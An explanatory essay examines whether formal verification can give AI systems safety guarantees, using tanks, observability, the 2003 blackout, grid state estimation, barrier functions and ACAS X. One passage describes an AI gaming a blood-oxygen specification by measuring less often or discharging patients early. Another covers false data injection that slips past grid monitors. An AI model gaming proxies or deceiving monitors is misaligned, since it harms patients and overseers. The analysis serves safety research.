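Economics has accounting identities as strict as the one for the tank, but the flows in an economy depend on what people decide to do. In a country without foreign trade, national income equals household consumption plus investment plus government spending. National accountants count unsold goods as investment in inventories, so the equation holds even if firms produce things that nobody buys.

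That is also why the equation cannot predict anything by itself. If the government cuts its spending by 10, national income might fall by 10, fall by 15 because households also spend less, or stay the same because private investment rises by 10. All of these outcomes satisfy the identity, which excludes only combinations that do not add up.

Stock-flow consistent models apply this bookkeeping to a whole economy. Every payment leaves one sector and enters another, and every financial asset is somebody else's liability. To get a prediction, the economist has to add behavioural equations, such as the share of their income that households spend. In the smallest version, there are only households and a government, which spends 24 a year and takes 20% of income in tax. If Y is national income and households spend a share s of what remains after tax, then

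Y = 24 + 0.8sY, so Y = 24 / (1 − 0.8s).

The table gives the results for two values of s.

| | Households spend 75% | Households spend 50% |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 60 | 40 |
| Tax | 12 | 8 |
| Household spending | 36 | 16 |
| Household saving | 12 | 16 |
| Government deficit | 12 | 16 |

The accounts balance in both columns, since income equals household spending plus government spending, and household saving equals government borrowing. But national income is 50% higher in one column than in the other, entirely because of differences in behaviour.

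Suppose the specification is that the deficit stays below 15. The identities alone cannot establish this, but if households always spend at least 60% of their after-tax income, the deficit is at most 14.8, which proves the specification. The proof has the same form as the one for the tank, but its assumption is much less secure. A pipe physically limits a flow, while nothing physical stops frightened households from saving half their income. The 60% would have to come from past data. Dalrymple and colleagues name the world economy as a system for which people may be unable to write a sufficiently accurate model by hand.

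The identities are more useful for rejecting plans than for certifying them. In the small economy above, a verifier could reject any budget that forecasts both a lower deficit and higher household saving, since the two are always equal. This check would catch a mistake in an AI system's proposal, but a budget that passes could still go badly.

### Dickson's objection

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the same gap exists in the physical world. His first argument is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to engineered systems in the world. Like Hatfield-Dodds, he thinks the hard part is matching the symbols to the real system. He writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets.

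Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so no such proof would address the other 80%. For AI systems in the physical world, he expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods.

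He is right that the proof for the factory tank is about the variable V, not the water. But whether V matches the water depends only on a few claims about pipes and pumps that an engineer can check, so his argument leaves strong guarantees possible in at least some domains.

Dickson also writes that no formal guarantees of this kind exist for any engineered system today. A reader of the essay offered ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, as a counterexample. A formal verification of ACAS X published in 2015 modeled the aircraft's motion as well as the software. However, the proof covered only part of the problem and assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. ACAS X is a good precedent for a conditional guarantee about moving objects, but not for the unconditional kind Dickson has in mind.

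Dickson's second argument is about complexity. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect a person, he says, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois chose a cell of two billion atoms for its simplicity and simulated 20 minutes of its life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Dickson adds that even with a perfect simulator, scientists would need detailed measurements of a particular body as a starting point. He thinks disinformation would be even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will read an answer or where they will post it. He concludes that most or all of the AI threats of greatest concern are too difficult to model formally.

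A coarse overapproximation would be enough, so a precise simulation is not necessary. But biologists have no overapproximation for viruses that would also let them certify a useful number of sequences as safe. Dickson's conclusion therefore holds for viruses because biologists lack such a model, not because the body has too many cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a general answer to worries about complexity. They argue that an AI system could endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI system might try, while an attacker needs a model of only one plan that works.

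A better world model would not be enough to prevent disinformation, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of it. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) claims more generally that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete, and works instead on safety bounds enforced by physical means.

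### The reply from physics

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, replied to Dickson under the essay that people do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws that matter here, citing Carroll. In Omohundro's account, experimenters have tested the core theory up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10. Everyday technology therefore operates at energies some ten billion times lower than the tested limit. The theory does not cover the centres of black holes or the first moments of the universe, but power stations and DNA synthesisers do not depend on those.

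Carroll claims only that physicists understand one level of description in one regime, not that they can calculate everything that happens there. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his paper, *The quantum field theory on which the everyday world supervenes* (2022), he admits he cannot give an airtight proof. He puts the burden on sceptics to say exactly how they would change a theory that has passed very precise tests. That seems reasonable, and an unknown force is very unlikely to make a water tank overflow.

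Omohundro also argued that proving something about a physical system does not require simulating it. His example was a weight on a spring. Its energy is ½mv² + ½kx², where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. If nothing adds energy, the total E never grows, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point, and nobody has to calculate its path to know this. Friction only removes energy, so the bound still holds with friction. The bound fails if somebody keeps pushing the weight in time with its swing, because the pushes are another unlisted inflow, this time of energy.

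He also replied that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, instead of having to verify whatever systems already exist. He agreed with Dickson that nobody can now determine which DNA sequences are harmful, but a synthesiser could refuse any sequence that lacks a cryptographic signature from a committee that had judged it safe. The proof would then cover the signature check and the machine's resistance to tampering, but not the committee's biological judgement. This makes the world model far simpler, but safety would still depend on the committee judging sequences correctly.

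Other readers disagreed about how much the known laws help with ordinary materials. One objected that engineers seldom derive their models from fundamental physics. Instead, they use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, take many of the numbers from experiments, and overbuild to allow for what the approximations miss. This reader said that a physicist who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen ice could not predict how water freezes under high pressure. Another reader replied that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out and can do a more accurate calculation when they need one. But the second reader was defending the laws themselves, and thought the objection was probably right about formal verification.

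### From known laws to a usable model

To use fundamental laws in a safety proof, a modeller needs a coarser model that provably allows everything the detailed one does. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a sound abstraction and define it formally. Let f be the detailed system's rule for one step, g the coarse model's rule, and a the translation from detailed states into coarse ones. Then the abstraction is sound if

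f followed by a ≤ a followed by g,

where ≤ means, roughly, "allows nothing beyond". In other words, if the real system moves and somebody then describes the result in coarse terms, the coarse model must already have allowed that description.

Suppose a coarse model of the factory tank records its volume to the nearest cubic metre, and the true volume rises by at most 0.4 cubic metres a minute. A recorded 6 can become a 7 within a minute, because the true volume might start at 6.4 and rise to 6.8. A model that adds 0.4 to the recorded value would keep it at 6, because 6.4 rounds to 6. That model is unsound, even though it follows from a true law and is correct most of the time.

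A sound version must allow the record to rise from 6 to 7 in one minute, from 7 to 8 in the next, and so on. After four minutes it allows a recorded 10, which could mean an overflow, so it certifies only three minutes of safety instead of ten. Recording the volume to the nearest tenth of a cubic metre extends this to nine minutes, but raises the number of possible states from 11 to 101. Five connected tanks would have about 10.5 billion possible states with the finer rounding, compared with 161,051 with the coarser. This tank has an easy formula that makes listing the states unnecessary, but many systems don't. Dalrymple and colleagues describe world models derived from physics as very ambitious and expect "immense computational complexity". They suggest building them in layers, as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

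Computer memory shows how a layer can fail in a system that people designed. Programmers assume that a stored bit changes only when a program writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, which Omohundro himself cited, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring ones. This disturbance is consistent with the known physics of the chip, but the programmers' model left it out.

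Conservation laws are unusual because they hold in almost the same form at different levels of description. Mass is conserved for molecules and for tanks, and charge for electrons and for cables, so an engineer can use these laws without deriving them from anything deeper. But resistance, friction and the flow through a hole depend on materials and wear, so engineers have to measure them and establish the range in which the measurements hold. Knowing the physics of a domain is therefore poor evidence that it is suitable for a safety guarantee. There is much stronger evidence if the specification follows from conserved quantities and flows that engineers can bound, and the proof doesn't require any fitted relation to be exactly right.

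## Measurable state and the limits of prediction

The ten-minute guarantee for the factory tank assumes that it starts with 6 cubic metres. Someone has to measure this volume, because conservation laws don't determine it. If the tank actually starts with 8, it can overflow after five minutes. One gauge is enough for one tank, but most systems have more state variables than sensors, so engineers must work out the rest from the readings they have. Control theory specifies exactly when this is possible.

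### Observability

A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. Villaverde (2018), in *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems*, calls two states indistinguishable if they would produce the same readings forever, and defines a system as observable if no two different states are indistinguishable.

Rudolf Kalman introduced observability in 1960, with a test for linear systems. In such a system, the state x is a list of n numbers that changes according to dx/dt = Ax, and the sensors report y = Cx, where A and C are fixed matrices. The first derivative of y is CAx, the second is CA²x, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹x, after which further derivatives add no new information. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, which means that its rows supply n independent equations for the n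 unknowns in x.

The state of a vehicle travelling along a straight road at a steady speed is two numbers, its position p and its speed v. Position changes at the rate v and speed does not change, so the rows of A are (0, 1) and (0, 0). The table applies the test to two possible sensors.

| Sensor | C | CA | Rank of the stack | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | Yes |
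| Speed | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | No |

If a car's position sensor shows 100 metres and then, a second later, 120 metres, the car averaged 20 metres a second. Speedometer readings alone can't show where the car is, however long anyone watches, because a car travelling at 20 metres a second gives the same reading at the start of the road as it does fifty kilometres along it. A driver who knows the starting point can add up the distance travelled, but if the speedometer reads 0.1 metres a second too high, the calculated position will be wrong by 360 metres after an hour.

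Villaverde stresses that observability depends only on the model's equations, not on how accurate or frequent the readings are. In practice, accuracy and frequency also matter. If each position reading may be off by 1 metre, two readings a second apart give the speed only to within 2 metres a second. Readings ten seconds apart give it to within 0.2 metres a second, but only if the vehicle's speed is constant, and a vehicle that brakes hard can stop in less than ten seconds.

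For nonlinear systems, the corresponding rank test is only local. Passing it shows that measurements can distinguish a state from nearby states, but not necessarily from distant ones. For example, the position of a clock's hour hand distinguishes 3:00 from 3:05, but not 3 a.m. from 3 p.m.

In the vehicle example, a sensor measures the position and the operator infers the speed. An inferred quantity is affected by any error in the model as well as any error in the sensor. A verifier that relies on inferred quantities uses the world model twice, to estimate the present state and to predict the next one, so a single mistake in the model can make both wrong.

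### Identifiability

A world model also contains constants, such as a cable's resistance. A constant is identifiable if the readings determine its value. Villaverde treats identifiability as a special case of observability, since a constant is a state variable that never changes.

Villaverde's main example is a model of how the body regulates blood sugar. Cells in the pancreas release insulin at a rate proportional to a constant p, and the insulin removes glucose from the blood at a rate proportional to another constant, s. Suppose doctors measure glucose and the mass of the insulin-producing cells, but not insulin. If p doubles and s halves, the patient has twice as much insulin that works half as well, and the glucose curve stays the same. The readings therefore determine the product of p and s, but not either constant alone or the insulin level. Villaverde says that taking the same readings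 more often or for longer cannot solve this. The doctors have to measure something else or learn one of the constants from another source.

Sometimes the problem is harmless. *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (2026) points out that particular combinations of parameters and states may be recoverable even when the individual ones are not. Here the product is enough to predict glucose, as long as nobody intervenes. But if an AI system starts injecting insulin, the effect of a dose depends on s and not on the product, so one patient could react twice as strongly as another with identical records. A safety proof would have to cover both patients until a small test dose was used to tell them apart. A model can therefore fit the records from before an AI system is introduced perfectly, while the effect of the system's actions remains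 unknown.

Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) separate this structural problem from a practical one, in which the readings are too few or too noisy, in *On structural and practical identifiability*. They call a constant practically identifiable if the data give it a finite confidence interval. To find the interval, a modeller fixes the constant at a series of values and refits all the other constants each time. If the fit never gets worse, the constant is structurally unidentifiable. If the fit gets clearly worse in one direction only, the data limit the constant on that side, and enough further data will limit it on the other.

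A common shortcut, the Fisher information matrix, uses only the shape of the fit near its best point. Wieland and colleagues show that it can give a finite interval when the true one is infinite. This error is serious in a safety proof because the modeller would use the interval as the set of values the proof must cover.

### How far ahead a measurement reaches

Every measurement has some error, and the system's dynamics can make that error grow. In a chaotic system, the difference between two nearly identical starting states grows exponentially, on average, while it remains small. An initial error e₀ becomes about e₀ × exp(λt) after a time t, where λ is the growth rate. A prediction is useful until the error reaches the largest size that the operator can tolerate, which gives

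horizon ≈ ln(tolerance / initial error) / λ.

With a growth rate of 0.5 per day and an initial error of 1% of the tolerance, the horizon is ln(100) / 0.5, or 9.2 days. Each tenfold improvement in sensor accuracy adds only 4.6 days. The middle column of the table assumes the model is exact. The right-hand column adds a model error that pushes the prediction off by a further 1% of the tolerance each day.

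| Initial error, as a share of the tolerance | Horizon with an exact model | Horizon with a small model error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 days | 4.3 days |
| 1% | 9.2 days | 7.1 days |
| 0.1% | 13.8 days | 7.8 days |
| None | Unlimited | 7.9 days |

With model error included, reducing sensor error from 1% to 0.1% extends the prediction horizon by less than a day, and even a perfect sensor gives a horizon of less than eight days. Beyond a certain point, the operator would gain more by spending money on the model than on sensors.

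The formula can estimate a horizon but cannot guarantee one, because the growth rate λ is a long-run average and errors may grow much faster in some states than in others. A verifier needs an upper limit on the growth rate in every state the system might reach.

However, the prediction horizon restarts with each new measurement. If a sensor reports every hour and each decision matters only for the next hour, an error that grows at a rate of 0.5 per day increases by about 2% between readings. A task in a chaotic system can therefore still meet ARIA's "predictable in principle" criterion. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection from chaos by including uncertainty in the world model, so that the guarantee weakens as the predictions do. This prevents the guarantee from claiming more than the predictions support, but it does not extend the horizon.

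### When errors shrink but the proof does not

In many engineered systems, errors in the estimated state shrink over time. Suppose a tank of hot water stands in a room at 20°C, and the temperature difference between them halves every hour. If an operator's estimate of the water's temperature is wrong by 8 degrees now, it will be wrong by 1 degree in three hours, even with no thermometer in the tank. The temperature is unobservable, but the estimate still becomes accurate after a while. The lecture slides *Dynamic Systems* (Glad, 2014) give two unobservable systems, only one of which allows an estimate that converges on the true state. For a vehicle with only a speedometer, an error in the starting position neither grows nor shrinks.

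Smaller errors may not help a verifier. Many verifiers keep a separate range for each variable because ranges are quick to compute with. Suppose two tanks each contain 50 cubic metres of water, and a pipe carries between 0 and 1 cubic metre a minute from one to the other. After ten minutes, the first tank contains between 40 and 50 cubic metres and the second between 50 and 60. Taken separately, these ranges allow a total from 90 to 110, although no water has entered or left the system and the total is still 100. If the floor can support only 105 cubic metres of water, the verifier rejects a safe system. The modeller can fix this by adding a constraint that the total volume of water stays constant.

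Rotation is harder to handle. As the weight on a spring in Omohundro's example swings, its position and speed trace a circle on a graph in suitable units. Suppose the verifier represents its uncertainty about them as an upright square on that graph. An eighth of a swing later, the square has turned by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright square that contains it is 1.41 times as wide. The verifier continues from this larger square and enlarges it again every eighth of a swing, so after one full swing its range is 16 times too wide.

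Adding friction does not solve the problem. If friction shrinks the real errors by 10% in each eighth of a swing, they fall to 43% of their original size after a full swing, while the verifier's range grows almost sevenfold. After a few more swings, the range is too wide to certify anything, even though the real system is coming to rest.

A verifier that can rotate its squares, or use circles, avoids most of this growth but needs more computation. The energy bound in Omohundro's example avoids it completely, because it limits how far the weight can move without requiring the verifier to follow the weight's path. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a conservative overapproximation "if feasible", and this kind of growth is one reason it may not be feasible. When a verifier fails to certify a system, the domain may still be suitable, and the proof may only need a different description of the same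 uncertainty.

### The state estimator in August 2003

Power grids have far more instruments than most systems, but sensors cover only part of each network. A state estimator combines the available readings with a model of the network to infer the voltage at every connection point and the flow on every line. Contingency analysis software then uses that estimate to simulate the loss of particular lines or generators and check whether the grid would keep operating. The *State Estimator Standards* (2006) of ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, require accurate, redundant readings and an accurate network model.

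On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across parts of the north-eastern United States and Canada. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how MISO, which monitored the reliability of much of the Midwestern grid, lost its estimate of the grid's state that afternoon.

MISO's estimator normally ran every five minutes. At about 12:15 it produced a result that disagreed badly with the readings, because a line in Indiana was out of service and nobody had linked its status to the estimator. An analyst switched off the automatic trigger while he looked for the fault, then corrected the line's status and had a good result by 13:00. He forgot to switch the trigger back on before he went to lunch.

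Somebody noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. It was in a neighbouring coordinator's area, and its status was not linked to MISO's estimator either. When an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, a MISO operator wrongly told him it was in service. The engineer kept trying to make the model fit until about 15:29, when the operator telephoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that the line was out of service. The estimator and the contingency analysis were running normally again by 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

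Data was plentiful throughout. Grid operators exchanged real-time readings every two to four seconds. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose lines were failing, lost its alarm software shortly after 14:14 and did not notice. The rest of its control system generally kept collecting valid measurements. From 15:05, FirstEnergy's grid could no longer withstand certain further losses without overloading lines, and its operators did not know this.

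MISO lacked only one fact, that the Stuart–Atlanta line was out of service. The investigators calculated that losing this line had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. The outage contributed to the blackout only by disabling the estimator. A system's state includes which lines and switches are connected, and one wrong entry about these connections can make thousands of correct readings unusable. Any operator therefore has to keep updating its model as the system changes.

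The estimator failed visibly. A large mismatch is evidence that the model or the data are wrong, so a gatekeeper could refuse to certify anything until the mismatch disappears, if the operator has something safe to do in the meantime. A working estimator might not have prevented the blackout, since the Task Force also blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system.

Similar failures still occur. *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015), from NERC, the organisation that oversees grid reliability in North America, reports that an estimator failed for 37 minutes and that nobody established the root cause. The failure also stopped contingency analysis, although raw readings continued to arrive. This time the regional coordinator's separate estimator kept working.

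### False readings that agree with one another

The readings in 2003 were correct, but an estimator also has to handle wrong ones. It looks for them by comparing each reading with the value that the estimated state implies, and it raises an alarm if the combined discrepancy exceeds a threshold. At the junction box in the earlier street example, 200 amps flow in and the three branches carry 90, 60 and 50. If a faulty meter shows 70 instead of 50, the branch readings total 220 amps, which doesn't match the 200 flowing in. But this check can't detect tampering if someone falsifies several readings so that they still add up.

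*False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Reiter and Ning, 2009) applied this idea to whole grids. The longer 2011 version (Liu, Ning and Reiter) shows that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration and can alter its meters could introduce errors of any size into some of the estimated quantities without triggering the existing checks. The attacks worked in simulations of standard test grids, including cases where the attacker could reach only particular meters or had the resources to compromise only a few. The assumptions about the attacker are demanding, as many meters are in physically protected substations, and the 2011 version discusses the practical constraints that limit such attacks. The work demonstrates a weakness in the checks but doesn't describe an attack on a real grid.

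The finding matters beyond electricity because adding more sensors is the usual remedy for unreliable ones. Extra sensors help when faults are independent, but readings can be consistent and still be wrong, just as a warehouse's stock records can agree with one another without matching what is on the shelves.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) reviews the defences that followed. Early ones protected a selected group of sensors with encryption and tamper-proof hardware, or used separate instruments to verify selected parts of the state. Both are expensive. Later researchers trained neural networks to recognise false data, but an attacker can disguise the data to get past both the network and the older check. Moving-target defence instead changes the electrical properties of some lines from time to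 time, so the attacker's knowledge of the grid goes out of date, but large changes make the grid more expensive to run.

Chen and colleagues combined the last two approaches. In their simulations, a changing pool of neural networks detected disguised attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy, and adding moderate changes to the lines raised accuracy above 99%. *ROAM* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to moving-target defence, and *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) looks for signs of false data generated by neural networks.

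An accuracy of 99% is useful to a grid operator, but a verifier cannot treat it as a bound on the probability of deception, because it was measured on simulated attacks and a real attacker would look for others. Protecting the sensors, which is the older and more expensive defence, suits a guarantee better. If the protected sensors are enough to make the state observable by themselves, false readings elsewhere cannot change the estimate much without contradicting the protected readings. The guarantee then depends on the security of a known list of devices, which engineers can inspect.

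### Dickson's challenge on initial conditions

Dickson extends his point about the starting data for a simulated body to most AI threats, using brain mapping as an example. In 2024, after years of work, scientists at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain. The map takes up 1.4 petabytes, and people still have to correct such maps by hand. A map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson could have added that a map of dissected tissue shows its structure but not what a living brain is doing, and a prediction requires both.

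Dickson also complains that Dalrymple and colleagues mention initial conditions only in a footnote and propose no solution. In the footnote, they concede his main point that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody could deduce from physics alone. They do suggest inferring those facts from data and describing the remaining uncertainty cautiously, with probabilities or ranges. But they give only one sentence of general direction, not a method, so the complaint is mostly fair.

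His challenge defeats any guarantee that requires a detailed model of a whole body or brain, but not the guarantee for the town's 100-cubic-metre water tank, whose state is a single number. The top-up rule keeps the volume far enough from both limits to allow for a gauge that is off by 2 cubic metres. The same gauge error would invalidate the ten-minute guarantee for the much smaller factory tank, but a modeller who knew about the error could start the calculation from 8 cubic metres instead of 6 and still prove five minutes of safety. Suitability depends on how many variables the specification involves and whether each has a sensor with a known error. Blood sugar is an intermediate case. The body has trillions of cells, but Villaverde's example has only three state variables, and a wearable sensor can measure one of them continuously. A verifier would still need ranges for meals, exercise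 and illness that are wide enough to cover what actually happens but narrow enough that some dose is safe throughout them.

A large power grid has good instruments but many variables. In 2003, the model that operators used to trace power transfers across the eastern North American grid included about 55,000 lines and transformers and more than 6,000 generators. Owners had no deadline for reporting changes in a component's status to the data exchange that supplied this model, and some updated their entries only once a day. If each of 55,000 entries is correct 99.99% of the time, an average of five or six are wrong at any moment. Dickson's challenge applies to large engineered systems in a milder form, because operators can measure every item but their records will seldom all be correct at once.

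### Whether sensors can register harm

Operators can know a system's state exactly and still be unable to tell from it whether anyone has come to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to describe the world in enough detail to express the safety specification. To monitor whether the specification is met, operators also need sensors that measure the variables it uses to define harm, or enough other information to infer those variables reliably.

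A voltage limit meets this requirement. A voltmeter at the junction box can directly check whether the street's voltage meets the 216-volt minimum. If the meter may be off by 2 volts, the operator requires a reading of at least 218. Manufacturers design appliances to work within the legal range, so engineers and regulators have already mostly settled which voltages count as harmful.

No equivalent instrument measures harm to a patient. Monitors report heart rate, blood oxygen and glucose, but harm also includes pain, a disability that appears a year later and the loss of a better result that another treatment would have given. To judge that loss, a doctor must compare what happened with what would have happened under the other treatment, which nobody can observe. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to use unobserved and counterfactual variables, such as how a group of wise people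 would judge an outcome. A modeller can include such variables in a world model, but if the model is wrong about them, the modeller cannot detect the error directly through later measurement and has no straightforward way to estimate how often the model is wrong.

The usual alternative is a proxy, something measurable that normally accompanies the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can become unreliable once an AI system optimises for it. Suppose a hospital specifies that no patient's recorded blood oxygen may fall below 90%, and an AI system decides when to take readings and whom to discharge. The system could meet the specification by measuring less often, or by sending patients home before they get worse. To prevent this, the hospital would have to set the measurement schedule itself and include discharged patients in the specification.

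One of the paper's examples, an AI system for medical diagnosis, shows how difficult the general case is. Its specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, and its world model is a model of the human body with all its complexities. Neither includes a limit that an instrument could check. A hospital could more realistically specify that a diabetic patient's glucose stays above 4 millimoles per litre, roughly the level below which doctors diagnose hypoglycaemia. A sensor can measure glucose with a known error, and doctors agree that very low values are dangerous, but the guarantee would cover only that danger.

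## Bounded actions and a safe fallback

A glucose sensor can show that a patient's blood sugar is falling, but the reading comes too late if an AI has already injected ten times the right dose of insulin. A safety guarantee therefore needs a limit on what the AI can do. It usually also needs a safe fallback, which is a simple action or controller that keeps the system safe when the main controller or the model is no longer trustworthy.

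An AI system's action space is everything it can do directly to its surroundings. The space is bounded if the modeller can state its limits and the operator can enforce them whatever the system outputs. For an insulin pump, the action space might be any delivery rate from 0 to 2 units an hour, with a mechanism that physically cannot deliver more.

### Commands, physical effects and consequences

Whether an action space is bounded depends on what the commands can do, not on how many there are. The insulin pump accepts infinitely many doses, but its actions are bounded because every dose is between 0 and 2. A software agent whose only command is "run this program" can do anything that a program can do on that computer.

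A bounded action can still have a large physical effect. The gates of a dam may have only two settings, open and closed, and an operator can easily enforce that limit, but opening them releases an enormous flow of water.

A small physical effect also does not limit what happens afterwards. Suppose two power lines supply a town that uses 100 megawatts, and each line can carry 60. With both lines connected, each carries 50. An AI system controls one switch, on one of the lines, and may open or close it. Opening the switch moves a few pieces of metal by a few centimetres, but the other line then has to carry the full 100 megawatts, its protective equipment disconnects it, and the whole town loses power.

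The same action is harmless on a night when the town uses only 40 megawatts. A fixed list of permitted commands cannot distinguish the two cases, so permission has to depend on the system's state and on what could happen next, because demand might rise past 60 megawatts before anyone can close the switch again.

### Which states are safe

We can write a rule of this kind for a warehouse robot on a straight track. Let d be its distance in metres from a wall and v its speed in metres per second. The specification is that the robot never hits the wall. The robot's brakes can reduce its speed by at least 2 metres per second every second.

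The robot is not safe merely because it has not yet hit anything. At 4 metres per second it needs v²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop, so if it is 1 metre from the wall, a collision is already unavoidable. The states from which it can still stop are those where

d ≥ v²/4.

These states form an invariant set, meaning that from each of them, at least one permitted action keeps the system in the set. Full braking is such an action because every metre the robot travels while braking also shortens its stopping distance by a metre.

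A barrier function turns the invariant set into a single number that is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. For the robot, that number is the spare distance, h = d − v²/4. A control barrier function adds a rule for choosing actions, which lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −kh,

where k is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Under this rule, h never falls faster than h(0) × exp(−kt), which never reaches zero, so the robot never leaves the invariant set.

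If a is the robot's acceleration, h changes at the rate −v − va/2, and the rule becomes a ≤ 2(kh/v − 1). The table gives the result for a robot travelling at 4 metres per second, with k = 0.5 per second.

| Distance from the wall | Spare distance h | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 16 m | Speed up by at most 2 m/s each second |
| 12 m | 8 m | Hold the present speed or slow down |
| 10 m | 6 m | Slow down by at least 0.5 m/s each second |
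| 6 m | 2 m | Slow down by at least 1.5 m/s each second |
| 4 m | 0 m | Brake fully |

The AI system can propose any acceleration, and a filter reduces it to the permitted limit if it is too high. Far from the wall, the filter seldom changes the proposed acceleration.

Finding a barrier function is much harder when a machine has dozens of state variables. ARIA hopes AI systems will search for barrier functions and similar certificates, some of them neural networks, while a small trusted program checks them. This approach makes sense because checking a certificate takes far less computation than finding one.

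The proof for the robot assumes that the brakes work immediately and at full strength. Suppose instead that they can take half a second to engage, and that the robot may accelerate at 1 metre per second squared in the meantime. Starting at 4 metres per second, it could travel 2.1 metres during the delay and reach 4.5 metres per second. It would then need another 5.1 metres to stop.

| Guaranteed braking | Delay | Distance needed at 4 m/s |
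|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s each second | None | 4.0 m |
| 2 m/s each second | 0.5 s | 7.2 m |
| 1 m/s each second (wet floor) | None | 8.0 m |
| 1 m/s each second (wet floor) | 0.5 s | 12.3 m |

A robot that relied on the first row but had the second row's delay would hit the wall at about 3.6 metres per second. The proof also assumes that the wall doesn't move. A car following another car needs a rule that also covers the other driver's braking.

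### Collision avoidance in the air

An aircraft cannot brake to a halt, so its safe actions are harder to find. The US Federal Aviation Administration's collision avoidance system, ACAS X, advises pilots how to adjust their climb or descent when another aircraft comes too close. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out when this advice is safe, extending the verification published in 2015.

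The version they studied has 16 advisories for avoiding a single aircraft. They range from "do not climb at more than 2,000 feet a minute" to "climb at 2,500 feet a minute or more", and none involves a turn. The action space is therefore small and bounded, but the advice affects the aircraft only through the pilot. In the model, the pilot starts to comply within five seconds and then accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at a quarter of gravity or more. If the system strengthens its advice, she starts to comply within three seconds and accelerates at a third of gravity or more. Before she complies, she may accelerate the wrong way, up to a limit.

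The specification is that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. To find when the instruction "climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more" meets this specification, Jeannin and colleagues traced the weakest response that complies. The pilot accelerates upwards at exactly a quarter of gravity until she reaches 1,500 feet a minute, then holds that speed. Every other compliant path lies above this one. If the other aircraft stays far enough below the weakest path, or far enough to the side, it is also safe from the others, so only the weakest path needs checking. The team proved the resulting safe regions correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

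These proofs took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that automatically derives an explicit formula for such a region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to reuse the original safety proof when an engineer replaces the region's formula with an equivalent one.

A safe region shows when an advisory would work, but not whether ACAS X issues it at the right time. ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores that was too complex to verify directly, so Jeannin and colleagues compared the table with their safe regions. The table covers about 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice, and the comparison took a cluster of computers about eight days. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advice did not meet their condition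 but another advisory would have.

They found about 15 billion counterexamples. Many were harmless because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily. The team then proved a looser condition, which accepts advice if later advice can still make the encounter safe. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

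One counterexample to the stricter condition shows how a cautious-sounding action can cause harm. Two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and will pass each other in 20 seconds. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet a minute, while the other is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet a minute. If neither pilot acts, the first aircraft climbs 660 feet and the second descends 500, so they pass 560 feet apart vertically. But the advice from the table is "do not climb". If the first pilot levels off with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, her aircraft gains only about 70 feet and passes some 30 feet below the other, a near collision unless ACAS X changes its advice in time. The ACAS X engineers had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and were correcting it.

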